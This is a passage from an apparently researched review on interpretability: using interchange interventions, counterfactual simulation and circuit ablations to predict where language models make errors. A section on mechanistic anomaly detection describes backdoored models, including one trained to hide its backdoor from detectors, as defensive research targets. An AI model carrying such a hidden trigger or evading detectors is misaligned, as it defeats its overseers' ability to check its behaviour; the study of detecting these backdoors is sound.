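Y_i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1[i = l] + w_ref(r) · 1[i = r].

Here p, l and r are the positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ(p) that depends on where p is in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single item. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to the results of swaps. This formula lets all three mechanisms influence the same answer, whereas Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one algorithm.

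They compared the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the probabilities the model gave each item. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the formula scored 0.95 on average. A version with exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. Leaving out the lexical term lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group, and leaving out the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69 when the answer came first.

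Each prediction was of an average over 150 swaps, so the score of 0.95 reflects typical behaviour. The formula might still be poor at predicting which particular questions the model will get wrong.

Li and colleagues studied the positional algorithm in the same model with lists of ten items, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The model answered more than 98% of questions correctly, and they kept 512 prompts that it answered correctly. Only 24% of pairs were connected. Bucketing separated questions about the first three items and the last one, where the positional algorithm worked, from questions about the six in between. A classifier given only the item's position selected new inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded. With features from a sparse autoencoder, 98% succeeded, so position isn't the only thing that determines whether the algorithm fits.

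This is good evidence of partial implementation. The main bucket contains questions about four different positions, so most swaps within it should change the answer, and swapping inert activations would not change it. If the questions are spread evenly over the list, the positional algorithm fails on roughly 60% of inputs, while the model is wrong on fewer than 2%. So on at least 58% of inputs, the model gives the right answer without relying on exact position alone.

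### The language of a city

Li and colleagues also examined how Llama 3.1 8B completes sentences such as "People in Paris speak". They looked for a part of the activations that stores a city's language separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. Copying this part from a San Francisco prompt into a Paris prompt should make the model answer "English" without changing its answers about the other attributes. They searched for it with a version of distributed alignment search that trains for both goals at once.

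The alignment scored only 14.3% on new examples. Bucketing then produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with a score of about 98%. Cities with other languages scored very low. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder assigned new cities to the right bucket 90% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment captures a few large language groups rather than language in general.

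The scores of 98% don't establish that Llama uses this part of its activations to represent language, even for English and Spanish. When both cities are English-speaking, the correct answer after a swap is still "English", so swapping activations that have no effect on the answer would also score close to 100%. Swapping them would fail on every pair of cities with different languages, which is largely what happened. The rule from 2021, that a clique must include a swap that should change the answer, would have excluded a bucket with only one language.

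### Right answers outside the groups

These studies mostly show that a network can be right on inputs where it doesn't realize the proposed algorithm. They can't show whether errors are more common on those inputs. The two networks that Pîslar and colleagues studied made no errors, while Geiger and colleagues in 2021, and Li and colleagues in all three of their experiments, kept only correct answers.

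The discarded errors would have been few in any case. The logic network was wrong about three times in 1,000, and the model that answered questions about ten-item lists made at most 20 errors in 1,024 prompts. Longer lists should produce more errors. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the items, adding about 10,000 tokens, positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first item, and the lexical mechanism weakened. They suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The swaps show how the mechanisms change with length, but testing the explanation would require comparing runs that fail with runs that succeed.

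For this comparison, a researcher could use the classifiers to sort the wrong answers into the same buckets as the right ones, then check whether the error rate is higher outside the main bucket. For lists, the classifier that uses only an item's position would be safer, because it doesn't depend on activations that may be unusual when the model fails. A higher error rate in the middle of a list still wouldn't prove that the loss of exact position caused the errors, since items there may be harder to retrieve for other reasons.

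Before its training on sentences with "not", the BERT model in the 2020 study correctly answered 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. An error rate this far above chance suggests that BERT computed the relation between the two words but lacked the step that reverses it. Geiger and colleagues ran their swaps only after further training had raised BERT's accuracy on new sentences with "not" to 90%, so they didn't test whether the earlier version had computed the relation correctly when it gave the wrong answer.

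## Predicting wrong answers from intermediate steps

Huang and colleagues tried to predict a language model's mistakes, which most other studies discard. They first located a variable inside the model using only inputs that it answers correctly. They then checked whether the model still computed that variable on new inputs, and used the result to predict whether its answers were right. This is the most direct evidence that errors tend to occur when a model fails to carry out an algorithm, although the link is much stronger on some tasks than on others.

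### Counterfactual simulation

The main method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable out of the run in question and tests whether it works in other runs:

1. Collect verified inputs, which are inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run distributed alignment search on pairs of verified inputs to find the activations L that store the variable V.
3. Run the model on the test input t and record L.
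4. Run the model on k verified inputs, overwriting L each time with the recorded value. Compare each output with the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The score is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

score(t) = (1/k) Σ_i 1[ N(b_i, L ← t) = A(b_i, V ← t) ].

Here b_i is the i-th verified input, and N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm. The score is the IIA for a single source. A low score predicts a wrong answer on t. Averaging over several verified inputs reduces the influence of everything else in the activations.

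As an invented example, suppose that a network has learned to add three numbers written as digits, and the new inputs are written in words. On "five plus four plus two", the first two numbers add up to 9. The experimenter copies the activation for x + y from this run into four verified runs:

| Verified input | Expected answer | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 |
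| 4 + 5 + 6 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 13 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 8 |
| 7 + 0 + 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |

The score is 0.5. If "two plus six plus one" scored 1, the method would rank the network's answer to that question as more likely to be right. A second version averages the log-probabilities of the expected words instead of counting exact matches, so it needs no rule for recognizing the answer in the model's text.

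The expected answers depend on the value V should have on the test input, which Huang and colleagues take either from the input, as above, or from the model's own answer. If the model outputs "Peru" as a city's country, they can test whether copying that city's country variable into prompts about other cities makes the model output "Peru" there too. Using the model's answer is more practical, because someone who can work out the correct value from the input can often work out the correct answer too, and then doesn't need a prediction.

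### Value probing and the baselines

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researcher uses verified inputs to train a linear classifier that reads the variable's value from the located activations. The score for a test input is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. In the invented example, the classifier might give 97% to a sum of 8 on one input but no more than 40% to any sum on another, which would suggest that the network hadn't formed a clear sum on the second input.

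Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. The simpler is confidence, the probability the model gives its own answer. The other is a correctness probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, often those at the last token of the prompt. Unlike the two new methods, a correctness probe needs examples of the model's errors.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, also written AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. For a check that an answer simply passes or fails,

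AUC-ROC = ½ + (a − b)/2,

where a is the share of right answers that pass and b is the share of wrong answers that pass.

### Five tasks and ten changed conditions

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each of five tasks, Huang and colleagues located one or two variables under familiar conditions and then changed the prompts in two ways. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same.

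| Task | Variable | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Which of the two names is repeated | Chinese names (98% → 83%); new wording (98% → 71%) |
| PriceTag: is a price within a range? | Whether the price passes each of the two limits | New currency symbol (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
| RAVEL: which country is a city in? | The country | Prompt in Japanese (90% → 86%); different example cities (90% → 78%) |
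| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | New option labels (65% → 60%); a distracting extra option (65% → 55%) |
| UnlearnHP: pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% → 96%); new wording (97% → 92%) |

Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The variables for PriceTag are intermediate steps, whereas the decision to refuse is close to being the output, which matters for interpreting the results. The model may also have implemented the PriceTag algorithm only partially. When the price was below the lower limit, it seemed to answer "no" without checking the upper limit.

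### How well the methods predicted errors

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. The table compares counterfactual simulation and confidence on one changed condition per task, using the better-scoring version of each.

| Task and change | Familiar: confidence | Familiar: simulation | Changed: confidence | Changed: simulation |
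|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, different examples | 0.836 | 0.924 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

For Chinese names, the score had an AUC-ROC of 0.997. A simple pass-or-fail test with that AUC-ROC would pass fewer than 1% of wrong answers. Correctness probes scored only 0.607 in the same condition. When the wording changed instead, they scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

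On MMLU under familiar conditions, confidence did better than counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete algorithm, since the questions cover many subjects and share only a multiple-choice format. A model without legal knowledge can still select an option and store its position correctly, so checking the position can't reveal that gap. Errors caused by a confusing list of options are more likely to disturb the stored position, which may be why counterfactual simulation did better with the distracting option.

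Correctness probes beat counterfactual simulation under familiar conditions on PriceTag (0.955 to 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 to 0.919). On reworded UnlearnHP prompts, counterfactual simulation's lead over confidence was smaller than the variation between data splits. With the new currency symbol, the version of counterfactual simulation that averages log-probabilities scored only 0.624, about the same as confidence. Value probing was inconsistent, scoring 0.777 with the new currency symbol but only 0.611 with Chinese names.

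The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depends on how far conditions have changed. In one series of RAVEL prompts, two example cities from one country preceded a question about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

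Balanced test sets also make the predictions look more useful than they would be in practice, where most of the model's answers are right. The AUC-ROC of 0.856 for the new currency symbol could come from a check that 90% of right answers and 19% of wrong answers pass. At the model's actual accuracy of 91%, 1,000 answers would include 90 wrong ones. The check would flag 73 of these and 91 right answers, so fewer than half of the flagged answers would be wrong. That is still a much higher share than the 9% expected among answers chosen at random.

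### A test on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each one was correct. The researchers wanted to predict when this verdict was right. They used distributed alignment search to locate the verdict in six dimensions of the activations.

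The advantage partly carried over when the methods were fitted on programs in one language and tested on programs in another. On Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation and value probing both scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a correctness probe and 0.64 for confidence. The choice of the six dimensions seems to matter, since value probing on random sets of six scored between 0.48 and 0.61. On gpt-oss, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative.

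Every method did worse when the type of programming problem changed. When Campos and colleagues fitted the methods on contest problems and tested them on practical tasks, all the trained ones scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on Qwen3-Coder, below the 0.55 for confidence. In the other direction, the two causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.67 for confidence.

This experiment is a useful test of the methods but only a weak one of the claim about intermediate steps, because the located variable is the verdict, which is almost the same as the output. Nobody has yet proposed a series of steps by which these models judge programs, so the experiment couldn't show which step a wrong verdict comes from.

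### Why a high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions

Huang and colleagues found that, under familiar conditions, IIA and AUC-ROC rose together across layers and numbers of dimensions. But the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1, so the alignment with the highest IIA may not predict errors best. Some variables in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because they are so simple that the model computes them even when it goes on to give a wrong answer.

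The formula for a pass-or-fail check helps explain both findings. Researchers measure IIA on inputs that the model gets right, so it roughly estimates a, the share of right answers that pass. If a is only 60%, AUC-ROC can't exceed 0.8, even if every wrong answer fails. Improving a poor alignment therefore tends to improve its predictions. Once a is close to 100%, AUC-ROC depends almost entirely on b, the share of wrong answers that pass, which IIA doesn't measure.

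Suppose a network adds three numbers and stores the first, x, correctly on every run. Swaps of x always succeed, so its IIA is 100%. But x is also correct on every run that ends in a wrong answer, so a and b are both 100% and AUC-ROC is 0.5. Checking x + y, the sum of the first two numbers, would predict wrong answers better if the network's mistakes usually arose in that addition.

Campos and colleagues found that swaps of the verdict in layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss succeeded 91–95% of the time, but value probing there scored only 0.52–0.58 across programming languages, no better than with random dimensions. Value probing scored 0.56–0.68 in two earlier layers, where IIA was only 0.54–0.64. A plausible reason is that the later layers store a clear "Yes" or "No" whether the verdict is right or wrong. If so, a variable can be too close to the output, as well as too close to the input, to predict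 errors.

Huang and colleagues recommend using AUC-ROC to choose between alignments with similar IIA. This would favour variables whose values differ between right and wrong runs, but it wouldn't prove that the chosen variable is part of the model's method, because a spurious alignment could also predict errors if its activations happened to change when the model failed.

### What the predictions leave open about causes

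Counterfactual simulation copies activations out of a failing run without changing that run, so it can show that a variable is abnormal when the answer is wrong, but not that restoring the variable would have corrected the answer. For example, unfamiliar wording might disturb both the variable and, separately, whatever caused the error.

The method also doesn't identify which kind of fault occurred. Suppose that a network answers 10 for 1 + 3 + 5. The question implies that x + y is 4, but the network's answer implies that it is 5, assuming the final addition was correct. Whether the method detects the error depends on which of these values the experimenter uses:

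| Source of the error | What the activation holds | Using 4, from the question | Using 5, from the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No particular sum | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong value | 5 | Detected | Missed |
| Overridden step | 4 | Missed | Detected |

A single AUC-ROC combines all the errors, but an experimenter who knew the correct value could calculate both scores and use the difference to separate wrong values from overridden steps.

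Predictions may also succeed because they pick up on how difficult a problem is. In the experiments on code, several programs addressed the same problem, so Campos and colleagues could compare right and wrong verdicts within a problem. In this comparison, the scores on Qwen3-Coder across programming languages fell to about 0.62 for all the trained methods, and the causal methods lost their advantage. The methods had mainly been detecting problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. A score that reflects difficulty can still help decide what to check, but it is weaker evidence that a particular step failed on a particular input.

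Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, report evidence against this. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of parentheses. During training, checking whether a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses always gave the same answer as checking whether they were properly nested. The two checks give different answers for a sequence such as ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

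Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar sequences usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But when Li and colleagues removed the contribution of such heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. A feature can therefore be a good predictor of which rule a model will follow without being a step in the algorithm. The comparison was between different models, so it doesn't show that such features would predict individual errors within one model.

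### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to name the variable first. Paul Christiano described a more general approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano proposed explaining how a model normally produces a certain output, then flagging any input on which it produces the same output in a different way.

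Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber will replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Looking for unusual inputs isn't enough to detect the difference, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

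The approach needs a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC was still trying to develop. Christiano suggested testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model to change its behaviour. He also suggested natural cases, such as a story written by a language model in which a character gives a wrong answer. The model may write that answer because it can't produce the right one or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

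Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a range of detectors on models with two ways of answering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with new names.

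The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked for every model and task. On Llama, the average AUC-ROC was 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, although Llama had learned the faulty rule on both tasks. Many of the detectors measured how far activations were from those on trusted inputs, and these detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

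The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues could distinguish the use of an unusual method from a wrong answer. One detector on Mistral scored 0.84 on questions where the two methods agreed and 0.81 where they disagreed, so it identified the unusual method about equally well whether or not the answer was wrong. Such a detector would also flag right answers that a model reaches without its usual algorithm, so it can serve as an error detector only if unusual methods usually give wrong answers.

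*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares changes in loss rather than activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on trusted inputs and on the test input. The test input's loss measures how strongly the changed model still favours the original answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation between the test input's loss and the losses on trusted inputs suggests that the model is using different machinery for the test input.

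This method worked very well for detecting backdoors in language models. In one test, a small Gemma model answered normally unless a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the best detector scored 0.91.

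It is unclear whether this would help with ordinary mistakes. A backdoor is a separate mechanism that someone added deliberately, whereas a model that adds 27 and 64 incorrectly may be using almost the same mechanism as when it adds correctly. The method also needs many runs with changed weights, and a set of inputs on which the model is known to use its normal mechanism as well as answer correctly. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm suspicions raised by a detector that needs less computation.

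### Predicting failures in advance

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of models should predict failures before anyone observes them. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, if researchers found that a translation model represents professions and genders in overlapping ways, they could predict that it will mistranslate sentences about female doctors and test this, even if the training data never mentions female doctors. If the model translated the sentences correctly, that would be evidence against the explanation.

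Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes) meets all three standards. They don't rate counterfactual simulation, which partly meets the third because it ranks answers before anyone checks them, so its predictions can be proved wrong. But it has to run the model on each input first, and it doesn't specify which kinds of input will produce wrong answers. A more demanding test of an explanation would be to use it to predict, before running the model, which inputs will produce wrong answers and what those answers will be.

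*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that poses a similar problem for olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved and must predict from the model's behaviour and internal activations whether it will also solve altered versions. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. To generate the altered versions, Štefánik and colleagues are writing each solution as a short program with separate steps. These programs could serve as high-level algorithms, but neither the probe nor the classifier checks whether the model computes the steps.

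## Whether an isolated circuit repeats the model's mistakes

Counterfactual simulation tests one variable at a time. Researchers can also test a whole explanation at once by running only the model components and connections it includes, which they call a circuit. They ablate everything else, replacing each component's output with an average or with its value on another input. If the circuit performs the computation behind the model's behaviour, it should give the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked this separately for the models' right and wrong answers. Many circuits reproduced nearly all of the right answers but failed to reproduce most of the errors.

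### The indirect object circuit

Their main example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its 26 attention heads form seven groups. In the table, the giver is the person named twice (John in the earlier example) and the recipient is the person named once (Mary).

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the giver's second mention, find the first mention and record its position |
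| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the giver's first mention, record the name that came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the giver's second mention, use that record to locate the first mention |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, read what the model has stored at the giver's second mention and steer the name movers away from the giver |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy a name, normally the recipient's, to the output |
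| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if an experimenter disables the name movers |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject", which is the giver. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. A head's weight on an earlier token depends on how well a query computed from the current token matches a key computed from the earlier one. With the changed queries, the name movers put less weight on the giver's name and more on the recipient's.

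The S-inhibition heads receive mostly information about position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output that encoded a different position for the giver's first mention. This had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' own output. Changing the giver's name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the circuit's main intermediate variable is close to the order of the two names.

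### Circuit faithfulness scores

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that each contained three different names. This average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, but carries no information about which name occurs twice. The recipient's score exceeded the giver's by an average of 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, which is 87% as large.

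*MIB* uses a normalized version of this comparison:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average lead of the right answer, N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, 1 means its average lead equals the full model's, and a score above 1 means its lead is larger. *MIB* points out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes, to find the parts that help a model do a task and to find all the parts that affect its answers. A score of 1.4 is excellent for the first purpose but poor for the second.

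Even a score of exactly 1 is weak evidence of whether a circuit repeats the model's errors if those errors are rare. Suppose a model's lead is 4 on 99 sentences and −1 on the one it gets wrong, for an average of 3.95. If the fully ablated model has a lead of 0, a circuit with a lead of 4 on all 100 sentences scores 4/3.95, or about 1.01, even though it does not repeat the error.

### Looking for the worst cases

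Researchers knew before 2026 that averages hide disagreements between a circuit and its model on individual inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the indirect object circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. On some, the circuit's lead was hundreds of times the model's, and on others it had the opposite sign. The average also depended on the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the typical score well above 100%.

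uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from their models. They measured the difference between the two sets of output probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical. When the replacement activations came from sentences with the same place and object, the average divergence for the indirect object circuit was 0.59 and the largest was 8.83. In all ten of the worst cases, the model correctly named the recipient and the circuit named the giver. Seven of the ten sentences were about a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, although their sentences used only eight objects. A circuit for a different task, completing a range of years, held up much better. Its most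 likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

Testing a circuit on sampled inputs can miss the input where it differs most from the model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use software that can prove statements about a neural network for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. They join the model and the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then use the software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. Within that region, a circuit with such a proof must repeat any error in which the model's score for its chosen answer exceeds every other score by more than 2δ, because each score differs by at most δ between the model and the circuit. Their experiments are on vision models, and nobody has yet produced a comparable proof for the indirect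 object circuit.

### Separate agreement on right and wrong answers

A worst-case search finds large disagreements between the circuit and the model, whether or not the model was right. Zhang and colleagues instead group the inputs by whether the model answers correctly, then calculate how often the circuit gives the model's answer in each group. The circuit matches an error only if it gives the same wrong answer.

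GPT-2 small ranked the giver's name above the recipient's in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. The table shows results for Wang and colleagues' manual circuit and for circuits from three automated methods, all under mean ablation.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
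| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The comparison is between two names, so when a circuit doesn't repeat the model's error, it gives the correct answer, which is the recipient's name. The manual circuit is therefore right on about 85% of the sentences that the full model gets wrong.

All three automated methods looked for circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. But the model made errors on only about 1% of the sentences the methods used, so a circuit could fail to reproduce those errors and still match the model closely overall. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, the circuits matched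 37.0% of errors on average, up from 9.3%, but the share of right answers they matched fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because similar gaps appear where errors are common. Zhang and colleagues found a circuit in Gemma 2 2B using a set of hard school science questions, 38% of which the model got wrong. On new questions, the circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its errors.

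Some circuits reproduce errors well. A small four-layer model completes descriptions of Python functions by predicting the next argument name from 14 candidates, and it is wrong about 35% of the time. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections gave the same wrong name on 69.4% of these errors and matched 65.6% of the right answers. On this task, a narrow gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors can also mean that the circuit matches few right answers. The manual circuit's gap shrank from 41 points under mean ablation to 8 points under resample ablation, which takes replacement values from another input. It shrank mostly because agreement on right answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

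### Matching on the model's margin

Models often make mistakes on close calls, where two answers have similar scores. Removing most of a model changes its scores slightly on every input, which can reverse a close call whether the model was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had nearly the same margin between the two highest scores.

Comparing the errors only with right answers that had similar margins removed some of the gaps on science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers, 46.7% of the right answers with margins similar to the errors', and 54.9% of the errors. The circuit therefore had trouble with close calls in general, not with errors in particular. For Gemma on the easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes.

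Every gap remained on indirect objects. The matched figures also help explain what the ablation method does. The next table gives the share of sentences on which each circuit named the giver, an answer that matches the model's only when the model errs.

| Circuit | Mean ablation: model wrong | Mean ablation: model right | Resample ablation: model wrong | Resample ablation: model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
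| Manual | 14.8% | 5.1% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| ACDC | 11.3% | 8.9% | 24.1% | 19.1% |
| EAP-IG | 42.4% | 18.1% | 51.8% | 26.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.1% | 7.0% | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Using resampling instead of mean ablation raises the manual circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 15% to 40%, but the circuit also names the giver far more often on comparable sentences that the model gets right. The difference in how often it names the giver on the two kinds of sentence is about 10 points under mean ablation and 11 under resampling, so the circuit hardly gets better at telling them apart. The EAP-IG circuit does distinguish them, by about 25 points under either method. It is also much larger, with 6,498 connections compared with 402 for ACDC.

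### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues next searched for the parts missing from the manual circuit. Its heads operate only at certain tokens, so the 3,574 candidates included new heads and existing heads at new positions. The researchers used gradients to shortlist candidates, then tested those on training sentences. Their scoring rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, and penalized circuit size and any loss of more than half a percentage point on right answers. The search produced 63 additions.

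On 26,000 new sentences, the original circuit matched 14.2% of the model's 225 errors and the extended circuit matched 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits extended with the same number of random heads, in a similar structure, matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. A larger circuit therefore reproduces more errors almost regardless of which heads are added, but the chosen heads increased the match far more than random ones did.

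Another control tested whether the restored heads simply make the circuit favour the giver. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the giver's score, just large enough that the circuit lost as many right answers as it did with the extension. With the bonus, the circuit matched only 20.4% of errors. The restored heads must therefore provide information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

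The extended circuit is still a poor detector of errors. It reproduced 137 more errors, but it also lost 0.4 points on right answers, which amounts to 106 sentences because right answers are so common. It named the giver on about 445 sentences, and the full model did so on only 169 of them. In a further check on 5,200 sentences, the loss on right answers was larger, at 0.85 points.

### Two routes to the wrong name

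With the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues could trace how the restored heads change the answer. In one of these errors, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney".

Most of these errors pass through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the original circuit. The restored heads bring in information related to the object, here the bone, and this changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the giver's second mention. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers put more weight on the giver. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took only the altered S-inhibition signal from the extended circuit and fed it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, which then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 sentences.

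The researchers tested the object's role by rerunning each sentence with "snack" as the object. They took the information that the restored heads had collected from the object's position in this run and put it into the extended circuit's run on the original sentence. The circuit then named the recipient on 107 of the 137 sentences. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' output held at its earlier value, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer largely through the S-inhibition heads, but 39 corrections didn't need them.

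This result fits the earlier finding that the circuit and the model differ most on certain objects, but it doesn't show which property of a bone or a kiss matters. The swap also took place inside the extended circuit, so it is weaker evidence that the object has the same effect in the full model.

The other route changes how the model represents the recipient. Five heads in the first layer act at the recipient's name, and later feed-forward blocks transform their output, which changes the keys that the name movers use to find that name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the recipient less, and the negative name movers, which push its score down, retrieve it more. Copying only these keys into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 35 of the 137 sentences, while copying the keys from other positions never did. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, there must be at least 18 sentences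 on which either change alone produces the wrong name.

These counts cover only errors that the extension recovered. It still missed 56 of the 225, and nothing in the experiment explains those.

### Right answers that come from the ablation

It doesn't follow that the model works out the right name on these sentences and that something outside the circuit then interferes. A study of the same circuit on slightly different sentences shows why.

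The three-step algorithm discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues used this to predict the model's failures. They inserted a sentence that mentions the recipient again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the words about the gift. GPT-2 small then preferred the giver 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated the giver instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that errors become more common when a step of the algorithm fails, although the model still preferred the recipient more than three quarters of the time when both names were repeated.

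In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on sentences of this kind. The circuit was almost always right, and its average lead for the recipient was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. When the recipient was mentioned a third time, the circuit's lead rose to 3.17 and the model's fell to 1.23.

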